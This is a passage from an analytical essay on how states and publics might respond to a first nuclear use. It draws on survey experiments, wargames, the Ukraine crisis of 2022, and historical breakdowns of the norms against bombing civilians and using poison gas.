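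A nuclear attack by a state outside the treaty might do the treaty less harm. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are the obvious candidates, and Fitzpatrick thinks an attack by one of them would convince many governments that the treaty's rules should apply to everyone. India's 1974 nuclear test had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it led supplier countries to create a system of export controls.

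### What people say about invented strikes

Survey experiments offer some evidence of what people would make of a first use, though most of the respondents have been Americans.

Most Americans surveyed in *Atomic Aversion* judged nuclear strikes by their military usefulness. Those who opposed the strikes seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

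After a first use by someone else, that precedent would already exist. Some of these opponents might conclude that there was little left to protect, while others might still want to keep nuclear use from becoming a pattern. The study cannot show how many would take each view, but it suggests that a first use could weaken much of the American public's opposition.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the survey in which most Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians, re-created the choice the United States faced in 1945. In the mock news story that respondents read, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, Washington imposed severe sanctions after catching Iran violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States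 could then continue a ground war or use a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Sagan and Valentino considered the survey a conservative test because a questionnaire cannot reproduce the urgency and emotion of a real war, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons*.

Schwartz ran a version of the Iran experiment with about 900 Americans in July 2021, this time with a nuclear strike expected to kill 100,000 civilians. 53.7 percent said they would approve if the American government decided to strike. But only 40.1 percent preferred the strike to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to withdrawing. Many people would evidently go along with a nuclear attack that they would not have chosen. Polls taken after a real first use might therefore show considerable approval without showing that the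 public wanted another.

Three of Schwartz's four experiments described a strike that had already taken place. In one of them, about 800 Americans read that an attack on a terrorist group's atomic weapons laboratory had killed 1,000 civilians. About 54 percent approved when the attacker was the United States or France, but only about 40 percent did when it was Russia and 44 percent when it was Pakistan. More than 650 Indians read a similar story and also approved less of a strike by a rival, Pakistan.

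The lower approval for rivals does not seem specific to nuclear weapons. In another experiment, with more than 900 Americans, Schwartz varied whether the attack was nuclear or conventional and found that respondents also approved less of a conventional attack when Russia carried it out. If people judge a first use largely by who did it, one group of countries could see a strike as a success worth copying while another sees the same strike as an outrage.

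These experiments show how people might judge a first use, but not what they would want to do next. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people told that one state had used a nuclear weapon would then support using one in a separate war. Such an experiment would supply the most important missing evidence for the argument about a cascade, and it would not be hard to run.

Findings from other countries are mixed. Schwartz reports that attitudes in Britain, France and Israel largely resemble those in the United States. In an experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco about a war with NATO in the Baltics, Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs.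 Schwartz points out that such adversaries could fire back, which makes it easier to oppose using nuclear weapons against them. A successful nuclear strike on a state without nuclear weapons might not change these respondents' minds about striking a state that has them.

A first use would also bring fear and terrible images, and experiments suggest these can have opposite effects on support for nuclear use. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that Americans' support for nuclear strikes fell when they received vivid information about the consequences. In its summary, the War Prevention Initiative says moral concerns and self-interest both played a part. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes an experiment by Doreen Horschig in which Israelis showed high support for nuclear use when they faced a threat, and were more likely to support a strike when reminded of their own mortality.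 The images might therefore strengthen restraint more in distant countries than among people who thought they could be attacked next.

A study published in 2026 is relevant to how people would judge a small strike that succeeds. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked more than 1,000 Americans about strikes in support of Japan in a conflict with Russia or China, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* They varied the type of weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success separately to measure the effect of each. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that respondents favored strikes with fewer casualties even when they were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon still mattered when deaths and effectiveness were the same.

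The result suggests that a strike with few casualties would meet less opposition than the destruction of a city, but that people would not treat the weapon as just another bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the Iran experiments, in which many respondents accepted enormous civilian losses. One difference is that respondents in the Iran experiments were weighing those losses against the lives of American soldiers. After a real first use, public support might depend largely on whether people saw the strike as a way to win or as a way to bring their own troops home.

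### Does public opinion count?

The obvious objection is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A leader would decide with a few advisers, possibly in minutes. They would know far more about the risks than someone answering an online survey, and would have a better idea of whether the first use had worked.

Schwartz replies that leaders pay attention to public opinion and that officials may not think very differently from the public. He cites Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 pairs of results from experiments on both groups. In more than 98 percent of the pairs, a change in the scenario moved officials and the public in the same direction. But two groups can move in the same direction from very different starting points, and officials in wargames have often been reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

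Researchers tested the objection more directly in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked 103 members of the British parliament and 826 American and British government employees to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of their own country's troops in an attack that included chemical weapons. Some participants read that 81 percent of citizens supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

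The share of the American employees likely to recommend a nuclear strike rose from 34 percent when polls showed that the public opposed it to 57 percent when they showed that the public supported it. The share rose from 26 to 42 percent among the British employees and from 19 to 35 percent among the members of parliament, though the parliamentary group was so small that its difference could be due to chance.

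In a second scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons against the participants' own forces and a South Korean port. More of them favored a nuclear response than in the Iranian case, but public opinion made less difference, and its effect on their advice was clear only among the British employees. Participants seem to have given more weight to other considerations once their own country had suffered a nuclear attack. Officials in a third country might still heed the public when deciding whether to copy a strike that had succeeded elsewhere.

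Public opinion could also matter by shaping what governments believe about each other. In a third scenario, Pakistan used nuclear weapons on Indian troops. When the American employees read that most Indians opposed nuclear retaliation, 61 percent thought India's leader would probably want it anyway. When they read that most Indians supported it, 82 percent did. If a first use proved popular in the country that carried it out, or in countries friendly to it, rival governments might expect more nuclear use and prepare for it, whatever those countries' leaders privately intended.

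The participants worked in policy, but few if any would be present when a president or prime minister made the decision. All of them lived in democracies, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about Russia, China or North Korea, where the leader's own view of whether the first use had been worthwhile would probably matter more than the public's.

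## How other states would respond

Whether a first use benefits the state that made it depends partly on how other governments respond. They could retaliate with nuclear weapons, attack with conventional ones, rely on sanctions and isolation, or do very little. A nuclear reply would be a second use, so the choice matters for restraint everywhere as well as for the war. Most research on this choice concerns the United States, which has promised to defend more than thirty allies and can act almost anywhere.

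### Doyle's case against a nuclear reply

At the 2019 Johns Hopkins APL workshop on a North Korean first use, Thomas Doyle, a political scientist at Texas State University, argued that a nuclear reprisal might restore deterrence but could not preserve the taboo. If North Korea attacked American bases in East Asia with nuclear weapons and the United States struck back in kind, fear of another reprisal might keep North Korea from using them again. But North Korea would have gained no reason to find nuclear use abhorrent, which is what the taboo depends on. Other governments would also see the United States use the same kind of weapon after condemning the attack.

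Doyle began with five maxims from *Nuclear Ethics*, a 1986 book by the political scientist Joseph Nye. Two of them are that self-defense is a just but limited cause and that governments must not treat nuclear weapons as normal. Doyle found that the maxims allow a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack but do not require one, and concluded that they are too permissive for anyone who wants to keep the taboo. He recommended that the United States and its allies respond together with conventional force and diplomacy, and that the United States try to get North Korea to accept the norm.

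The argument depends on what the taboo prohibits. Tannenwald's version prohibits only first use, so a reprisal would not violate it. Doyle needs a taboo on any use. He has some grounds for this, since a reprisal would burn and irradiate people just as the original attack did. But people often accept acts in self-defense that they condemn in an aggressor, and many would probably see a nuclear reprisal that way.

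Restraint could also return without the taboo. Most people would still be very relieved if every nuclear state held back for the next fifty years only because it feared reprisal. Doyle has a good answer to anyone who wants a nuclear reply for the sake of the taboo, but less to say to someone who wants no further nuclear use, whatever the reason for restraint.

Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, also favors conventional responses, but on grounds of law, ethics and effective deterrence. He thinks American forces should never plan to use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could destroy. For the few targets too deeply buried or hardened for conventional weapons, they should use the lowest yield possible. He also rejects "belligerent reprisal," a legal doctrine under which a state whose civilians have been attacked may attack the enemy's civilians in return.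 He points out that when North Vietnam tortured American prisoners, few people argued that the United States could torture North Vietnamese ones. Sagan's rules would still permit a nuclear reply in rare cases, whereas Doyle thinks any nuclear reply would damage the taboo.

### The case for answering in kind

Supporters of a nuclear reply usually credit deterrence, more than any taboo, with preventing nuclear war, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* does. If they are right, a nuclear attack that drew no nuclear reply would weaken the main source of restraint. Other nuclear states might conclude that they could use a small weapon and face only conventional war. A government already losing a conventional war might accept that risk.

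If the United States did not use nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on one ally, its other allies might decide that its promise of nuclear protection was worthless.

Participants in the Johns Hopkins APL workshop could not dismiss the idea that nuclear retaliation would restore the taboo through the horror and fear it caused. One participant suggested a massive nuclear retaliation, followed immediately by diplomatic efforts to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The retaliation would deal with the military threat, and renouncing the weapons would re-establish the taboo. But a country that had just devastated another would be unlikely to persuade other governments to show restraint, and two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve the treaty.

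A conventional reply could be severe. If it destroyed the forces that had launched the weapon and reversed the attacker's gains, other governments would see that the attack had failed. The United States might be able to do this to a Russian army outside Russia. A country with weaker conventional forces and no powerful ally could not, so it would have a stronger case for a nuclear reply.

A nuclear reply would also work only if an enemy bold enough to use a nuclear weapon were cautious enough to stop after being hit with one. A leader who attacked believing that nobody would dare to retaliate might stop. A leader who attacked out of desperation would be less likely to, because the reply would make the situation more desperate.

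### Four attacks by North Korea

The workshop's organizers gave participants four scenarios. Each involved one to five nuclear weapons, because there is less doubt about how the United States would respond to a larger attack. Participants judged which response was most likely and which would do the least damage to the taboo.

| North Korean attack | Most likely response | Response least damaging to the taboo |
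|---|---|---|
| During a new Korean war, two weapons kill 50,000 troops and 10,000 civilians in and north of the Demilitarized Zone | Engage regional powers, launch a conventional strike to secure North Korea's nuclear weapons, and reserve the right to use nuclear weapons | The same, with emphasis on the norm of non-use |
| A missile apparently aimed at San Diego fails to arrive. Washington says it shot the missile down, but others suspect a malfunction | Investigate, signal readiness to preempt another launch, seek international condemnation and reassure allies | The same |
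| Fearing an American plot to overthrow him, Kim Jong Un fires five weapons at Japan, South Korea and Guam | Destroy North Korea's leadership and nuclear arsenal with nuclear and conventional weapons | Invade with conventional weapons only, under a UN Security Council resolution |
| A crude bomb made with North Korean material kills 10,000 people in Mobile, Alabama. A terrorist group that Iran supports delivered it | Launch punishing conventional attacks on North Korea, the terrorists and Iran | Use multilateral diplomacy to obtain UN authorization for punitive strikes |

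Participants expected a nuclear response only to the five-weapon attack. The likely response and the least damaging one also differed most in that scenario. In the Alabama scenario, the two responses differed mainly in whether the United States would seek international approval before striking.

The organizers warned that these answers might reflect bias in who attended, or that participants might have confused what they expected with what they wanted. Bias is plausible because the workshop was about minimizing damage to the taboo, and all four speakers treated the taboo as worth preserving. One of them, Sauer, had little doubt that President Trump, then in his first term, would choose nuclear retaliation if his advisers offered it.

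The organizers also thought participants had been too quick to assume that conventional strikes would work in time and that the UN would authorize them. Russia or China could veto a Security Council resolution, and the least damaging response to the five-weapon attack would then be an American invasion of a nuclear-armed country without UN approval. The organizers acknowledged that even a successful conventional attack might provoke North Korea to use more nuclear weapons. A conventional response, though it would best respect the taboo, could therefore lead to more nuclear explosions than a nuclear strike that destroyed North Korea's remaining arsenal.

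They concluded that the future of both deterrence and the taboo depends on people widely seeing any first use as a military and political failure. They were not sure that either conventional forces or nuclear weapons could bring this about.

### What officials chose in wargames

Wargames offer some evidence of how officials reason about whether to use nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined records of games in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war. There were 26 games between 1958 and 1972, according to a review of the study (Ludvik 2019, *Article Review 120*). Players explained their reluctance to use nuclear weapons by the danger of retaliation in twelve games, the weapons' lack of practical value in nine, and reputation in eight. They raised ethics in three games and precedent in only one.

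If precedent mattered so little to these officials, breaking the record of non-use would have removed few of their reasons for holding back. This supports the forecast that self-interest would restore restraint. But they most often cited fear of retaliation, and a first use that drew none could weaken that fear. The record of non-use was also much shorter then, and officials today may value it more.

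The counts are approximate, since Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. Players may also have had moral doubts they didn't express. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, notes that many people there had fled or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. More importantly, Pauly studied why players held back, which is a different question from how they would respond to an enemy that had used nuclear weapons.

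Officials in the Obama administration had to answer such an enemy in a secret game that Sagan dates to 2016. The journalist Fred Kaplan described it in his book *The Bomb* and in an interview, WJCT's *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022). Russia had invaded a Baltic country, NATO was winning, and Russia used a low-yield nuclear weapon to stop it. (Accounts differ on the number of weapons and the target.)

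Lower-ranking officials played the war game first, and some began discussing targets for a nuclear reply. Others objected that this missed the main point, which was that the world would punish Russia with every kind of sanction and isolation for ending the record of non-use. They argued that NATO should therefore keep fighting with conventional weapons. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* reports that a majority agreed with them after hours of discussion.

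About a month later, cabinet members and other senior officials considered the same problem. Someone again suggested fighting on with conventional weapons, and everyone else thought this would be a disaster. They believed that allies trusted the United States to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and that NATO would not survive if it failed to. The game ended after they decided to strike military targets in Belarus, an ally of Russia that had taken no part in the war.

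Both groups considered essentially the same situation and reached opposite conclusions, so any forecast of what a real president would do should be very tentative. The first group was thinking mainly about how the world would treat Russia, and the second about how allies would see the United States. The choice of Belarus also shows how hard it is to find a target for nuclear retaliation. A nuclear strike on Russia could bring one on the United States, and a strike on Russian troops in the Baltics would contaminate an ally, so the senior officials attacked a bystander to prove their resolve. Sagan thinks the lower-ranking group had the better strategy.

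In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper took part in an exercise in which Russia used a low-yield nuclear weapon against a NATO site. The person playing the president ordered a limited nuclear strike in return. Officials did not disclose what happened next. Former participants told The Cipher Brief that such games often stop after the first exchange because nobody can, or wants to, predict the rest. They are therefore least useful for judging whether a nuclear reply would end nuclear use or prolong it.

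A war game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California continued for longer. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, in which Russia used four nuclear weapons against NATO, sinking a French aircraft carrier. North Korea then made a covert biological attack and set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. Finally, China invaded Taiwan and sank an American aircraft carrier with nuclear weapons.

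In games played before the workshop, half of those representing the United States chose to escalate after Russia's attack, but most preferred to do so with conventional weapons. Players representing its adversaries took this as a sign that it feared nuclear weapons and lacked resolve. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that responding to Russia by conventional means alone "directly motivated more risk-taking behavior" in Asia. The workshop participants who represented Japan expected the United States to use nuclear weapons on roughly the same scale as Russia had.

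This is the most direct wargame evidence that restraint after a first use could invite imitation. But the scenario already had aggression spreading from Europe to Korea and then to Taiwan, which weakens the evidence because the players were not entirely free to ignore Russia's example. The workshop summary also describes NATO's response as purely conventional in one passage and as limited nuclear use in another, so it is hard to say which kind of restraint the adversaries were exploiting.

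Other parts of the game support a conventional reply. Experts playing Russia thought the worst outcome would be for NATO to keep fighting conventionally, since this would wear down Russian forces without the dramatic escalation that might divide the alliance. In the second round, these experts saw Russia's nuclear attack as a failed gamble that left its leaders facing recrimination and possible purges. But Buchanan and colleagues found no course of action that worked consistently, and American escalation sometimes achieved its purpose and sometimes failed disastrously.

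Michaels thinks scenario writers too often ignore the political context, which would help explain why nuclear use is so frequent in their scenarios. The players in all these games may therefore be responding to a nuclear attack that real leaders would have taken care to prevent.

### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

The United States had to plan for a possible Russian first use in the autumn of 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. On September 21, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all available means to protect its territory and that this was not a bluff. Nine days later, in a speech declaring four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, he said that the United States had created a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

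In October 2022, senior Russian officers discussed when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine (The National Security Desk, *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*). American officials said at the time that Putin had not taken part and that they saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use one. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, which it never did.

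According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), President Joe Biden wanted both to help Ukraine repel the invasion and to avoid a war between NATO and Russia that might escalate, and these aims were often in tension. His administration never published its plans for responding to a nuclear attack. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly warned of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia and said that Washington had been more specific in private. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, predicted that the United States would lead NATO in destroying Russia's forces in Ukraine and its Black Sea fleet.

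Petraeus was speaking only for himself, but other evidence points toward a conventional response. Sagan names Avril Haines and Colin Kahl among the officials who chose one in the 2016 game. By 2022 Haines was director of national intelligence and Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon. Neither would have made the final decision, however, and the more senior officials in the game had overruled the same advice.

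The United States also warned Russia directly. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, in a call on October 21 that the United States would reconsider every restraint it had observed in Ukraine if Russia used any nuclear weapon. He added that Russia would become more isolated than its leaders could appreciate. In November, the CIA director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn him of the consequences of nuclear use.

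China and India had more influence over Russia in some ways, because they were buying much of the oil that Western countries no longer wanted. On October 26, India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu that no side should resort to nuclear weapons. On November 4, China's president, Xi Jinping, said during a visit by the German chancellor that the international community should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, later said there was reason to believe that China had also told Russia directly not to use them.

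Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Putin said in late October that doing so would make no political or military sense, and in November his troops withdrew from the city of Kherson. The National Security Desk concludes that he backed down because he believed Biden would carry out his threat, even at the risk of general nuclear war. Nothing public from Moscow confirms this. Putin may have been bluffing, or waiting for a Ukrainian advance on Crimea that never came. He may also have cared more about China's opinion than about Biden's.

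The fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that the warnings were effective, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that Ukraine had a 20% chance of threatening Crimea that autumn, and that Russia would not have used nuclear weapons otherwise. The American estimate then implies a 10% chance of nuclear use overall. Suppose also that effective warnings would have cut this to 5%. The chance of no nuclear use would then be 95% if the warnings were effective and 90% if they were not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the warnings were effective should raise it to only about 51% after seeing no nuclear use. Records of what Russian leaders said to each other could be much stronger evidence, but those may stay secret for decades.

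The warnings may also have had little to prevent, because the risk may have been lower than it seemed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, argued that reporters, academics and officials often explained why the war might turn nuclear but left out the reasons for caution.

The Chinese and Indian statements are better evidence of how other states might respond to a first use. Both governments had declined to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, yet both objected to the possible use of nuclear weapons. A country that used them could therefore lose the support of governments that had tolerated its other actions. But China and India risked very little by criticizing a possible attack, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped buying Russian oil after a real one.

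### What governments could prepare

Outrage might not last long enough to restore restraint unless governments had planned how to use it. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Breaking the nuclear taboo*, Michaels describes a 1966 memorandum in which the CIA predicted that American nuclear use in Vietnam would cause "widespread and fundamental revulsion" and be one of the most important events of modern history. Yet the consequences it listed were fairly modest, including a probable UN resolution, a badly shaken NATO and some acceleration of proliferation. The CIA expected the war to continue and the Soviet Union to exploit the situation for propaganda without using nuclear weapons.

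In another estimate, from 1971, CIA analysts considered a Soviet nuclear attack on China. They expected the precedent to make the United States more inclined to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. This was only a forecast, but it is striking because the analysts were predicting how their own government would act in an unrelated war.

Michaels thinks the shock of a nuclear attack would briefly make large policy changes possible. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests. But the same shock would also help people who wanted more nuclear weapons, and he sees little sign that supporters of arms control have proposals ready. Having to improvise a response during a nuclear crisis seems much riskier than planning for the aftermath in advance, even if planning makes nuclear use look more acceptable.

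Military planning would have to start well before a crisis. The Johns Hopkins APL organizers recommended that the American government make restoring the taboo an objective after an enemy's first use and prepare effective non-nuclear responses for the president. They admitted that providing the conventional forces needed for those responses could be difficult and expensive. They also asked the intelligence agencies to study how allies and adversaries viewed both the taboo and retaliation. Fiona Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard (2026) warn in *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong* that governments may misperceive when their rivals would use nuclear weapons first, so even a well-prepared response could be designed for the wrong attack.

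Allies would need to agree beforehand on what counted as an adequate response. The senior officials in the 2016 game chose to use nuclear weapons largely because they thought NATO expected it. If allies had already accepted a plan for a conventional reply, they would be less likely to see that reply as abandonment. France would need to be part of the planning because it has its own nuclear weapons. Participants in the Livermore game feared that France would retaliate independently and that Russia would treat a French strike as an American one.

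Governments outside the war could also discuss in advance which trade they would suspend and what the country that used the weapon would have to do to regain it. Few would want to name a particular country, especially a friendly one, but a general commitment would be easier to make before anyone knew who the first user would be.

A state that had used nuclear weapons would also need a reason to stop. Livermore participants thought each side would need to make both its threats and its promises of restraint believable, and that excessive punishment could provoke new aggression. They doubted that anyone could impose a traditional victory on a nuclear-armed state and considered economic penalties more practical. Some allies in the game objected to leaving in power governments that had used nuclear weapons, even though removing those governments might have led to more nuclear attacks.

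The hardest decision is how much of the plan to announce. Some adversaries might become bolder if the United States promised never to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but if it promised a nuclear reply, a president who later chose a conventional one would appear to be backing down. A 2022 American policy document that Sagan quotes avoids both problems by saying that any North Korean nuclear use "will result in the end of that regime," without specifying the weapons. Washington could not credibly say the same to Russia or China, which could still destroy American cities. It could instead threaten to deny them whatever they were fighting for, and prepare to do so with conventional forces.

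## What happened after other prohibitions were broken

Nobody has broken the record of nuclear non-use, so the closest evidence about what would follow comes from other broken prohibitions. The useful questions about each are who broke the norm, whether the breach seemed to benefit them, who responded and how, whether anyone denied that the norm was valid, and how many similar breaches followed. The answers vary widely. In the Second World War, the same governments abandoned one restraint almost completely and kept another.

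### The bombing of cities, 1937 to 1945

Before the Second World War, most governments said that bombing civilians was wrong, but they had never settled what that ruled out. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, but a few soldiers or guns might be enough to make a town defended. Lawyers drafted stricter rules in 1923, including a list of permissible targets, but governments never adopted them. Britain bombed villages in Kurdistan to put down resistance to its rule. The Italian general Giulio Douhet and other theorists of air power argued that attacking cities at the start of a war would end it sooner and save lives, so the norm was being seriously challenged before its best-known breaches.

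In April 1937 German and Italian aircraft fighting for Francisco Franco in the Spanish Civil War destroyed the town of Guernica. Japan began bombing Chinese cities that summer, and in March 1938 Benito Mussolini ordered an attack on the center of Barcelona that killed hundreds of civilians. The United States condemned the Japanese raids as contrary to law and humanity. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament in June 1938 that deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal and that airmen must aim at identifiable military objectives. The League of Nations adopted nearly the same wording three months later. Neither Chamberlain nor the League defined a military objective, and no government that had bombed a city faced serious consequences for it.

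When Germany invaded Poland on September 1, 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked every government involved to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on the understanding that all their opponents would keep to the same rules (US State Department, 1939). Britain and France agreed. Adolf Hitler replied that he shared this principle and that his air force had orders to attack only military objectives, on the condition that the enemy did the same, according to Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament. German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the invasion, as a minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 1943). Roosevelt said he was deeply shocked (Roosevelt, *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, 1939).

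Britain and France did not respond by bombing German cities, and for eight months Britain and Germany mostly left each other's cities alone. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a RAND Corporation study, examines why. Hitler had no moral scruples about bombing cities, but he wanted to save his bombers for a final blow against an already beaten enemy, had no air bases close to Britain until he conquered the Low Countries and France, and hoped the British would agree to a settlement. British leaders did have scruples, but they also feared a devastating air attack that Germany could not yet carry out. An essay in *Airpower in 20th Century* adds that the war cabinet at first refused to let the Royal Air Force attack the industrial Ruhr, partly because Britain might be accused of starting indiscriminate bombing.

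That changed in May 1940, when German armies were breaking through in the west. On May 14 German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam. The next day the British cabinet allowed its bombers to attack targets that were not purely military but were closely related to the enemy's military effort. Ninety-six aircraft set out that night for refineries, railways and factories in the Ruhr, and only 24 crews claimed to have found their targets. Sallagar calls this the last identifiable firebreak that Britain crossed. He thinks the cabinet was responding both to the military crisis and to what it believed had happened in Rotterdam. *Airpower in 20th Century* attributes the decision to the crisis and says the plan had existed long before. If so, Rotterdam was mainly an excuse for what Britain already wanted to do.

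On August 24, German crews aiming at fuel depots along the Thames bombed London by mistake. Winston Churchill, who had replaced Chamberlain, ordered raids on Berlin the next day. Hitler then presented his mass attacks on London, which began on September 7, as a reprisal. Sallagar considers this a false excuse. He argues that Hitler had repeatedly postponed invading Britain because he was afraid either to launch the invasion or to cancel it, and that the spectacular destruction of London offered a way out of his embarrassment. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941.

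British leaders had thought of reprisal as tit for tat, in proportion to what the other side had done, and they assumed that Germany did too. But the Nazis called anything they wanted to do a reprisal. In the game described earlier, restraint returned after a short punishment because both sides could tell a punishment from a new attack. Britain and Germany could not agree on which attacks were punishments. Sallagar warned in 1969 that the same mistake could be far more disastrous in a nuclear war.

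British bombing of German cities grew more gradually. Heavy losses in daylight had pushed the Royal Air Force to fly at night, when crews could seldom find a particular factory. They began to bomb towns they believed contained military objectives, and eventually the towns themselves became the target. Sallagar says that when the cabinet made the morale of German civilians the "main aim" of the bombing in 1942, it was approving what its airmen were already doing. Stopping would have meant giving up the air offensive when Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. Officials justified the policy by arguing that the morale of German workers was a legitimate military objective.

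The raids became much deadlier as the Allies grew stronger. Allied bombers burned Hamburg in 1943 and Dresden in 1945, and a single American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. Bombing killed about 600,000 civilians in Europe and perhaps 500,000 in Japan. Harmon argues in *Are We Beasts?* that Allied leaders could and should have abandoned indiscriminate bombing late in the war, when they had more precise methods and Germany was already outmatched. The emergency of 1940 had passed by then, so it cannot explain why they continued.

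The bombing of civilians in the Second World War is the best historical example of a cascade, and it did not depend on anyone seeing the first breach succeed. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found little evidence that attacks aimed mainly at civilians had helped win it. Each side expected its own next raids to work better, and each had the means to reply. In a nuclear war, an enemy might therefore follow the first user even if the first strike had plainly failed.

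Governments also destroyed the norm without rejecting it. They still said they were attacking military objectives or answering an enemy's crimes, but they widened those categories to include whole cities. A nuclear explosion is much easier to recognize than a raid that strays too far from a factory, so the first breach of the nuclear limit would probably be more obvious. But if governments came to accept small nuclear strikes on military targets, they could stretch the definition of a military target as far as Britain did.

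### Rebuilding the norm against bombing civilians

The norm against bombing civilians recovered slowly. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 did not regulate aerial bombardment, and the following year the United States began burning towns and cities in Korea. Governments did not agree on a treaty that clearly restricted bombing to protect civilians until 1977, when they adopted the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but came to accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Public anger over Vietnam had made American leaders more sensitive to civilian deaths, and by the Gulf War of 1991 the American military had adopted procedures meant to limit them.

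New weapons made this restraint easier, because an air force that can destroy a factory without destroying the district around it gives up very little by sparing the district. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, compares the Second World War with the years from 1990 to 2004. Early in the Second World War, American crews joked that they could hit any city as long as it was big enough. By the later period, crews could hit a chosen window.

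Whether the norm against targeting civilians has recovered depends on how it is measured. Baker (2023), in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, a Boston College thesis, rates a norm's strength by what treaties provide and how often states and international organizations invoke it and criticize violations. By that standard, the norm weakened in both world wars but never disappeared. Baker finds that enforcement best explains when it was strong, and that the most powerful state often weakened it. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, looks at what armies did and concludes that limits on targeting civilians have generally failed. Syria's government dropped barrel bombs on its own towns in the 2010s, decades after the law had become clear.

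So restraint can return even after a total collapse, but in this case it took more than thirty years and probably needed a change in technology. Nuclear-armed states could not rely on having that much time.

### Gas in two world wars

The norm against poison gas broke down even faster the first time. The main European powers promised at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Britain denounced the attack but used chlorine itself five months later. By 1918, gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million, without giving either side a decisive advantage.

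Governments again banned the use of gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later and won the war. The League of Nations imposed limited sanctions on Italy for the invasion and lifted them within months of its victory. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Anyone in 1939 who judged by precedent would have expected gas in the coming war, and governments issued millions of gas masks.

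Yet no army made regular use of gas on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps, so conscience cannot explain why it held back on the battlefield. Its promise on gas was no firmer than its promise on bombing. Hansard also records that Germany promised to observe the Geneva Protocol for the duration of the war but reserved "full liberty of action" if an enemy broke it.

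Because the two promises carried the same condition, reciprocity alone can't explain why one lasted and the other didn't. Part of the explanation is probably that "no gas" is a simple rule, as Schelling pointed out, while a rule against bombing civilians requires someone to judge whether a railway yard is too close to houses to bomb. Gas was also less attractive to generals because it slowed their own advance and troops with masks could survive it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to the habits of each military organization. The Royal Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing and wanted to do it, while few officers in any army wanted to fight with gas.

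Accidents also had different effects. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas injured hundreds of people, but neither side started a gas war in response. Stray bombs on London in 1940, by contrast, helped set off attacks on capitals, but by then both air forces were already bombing every night.

If nuclear restraint resembles the restraint on gas, its prospects after a breach are fairly good, since both rest on a simple line and a fear of retaliation. But gas worked poorly against prepared armies, and nobody can be sure that a small nuclear weapon would also work poorly.

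### Iraq in the 1980s

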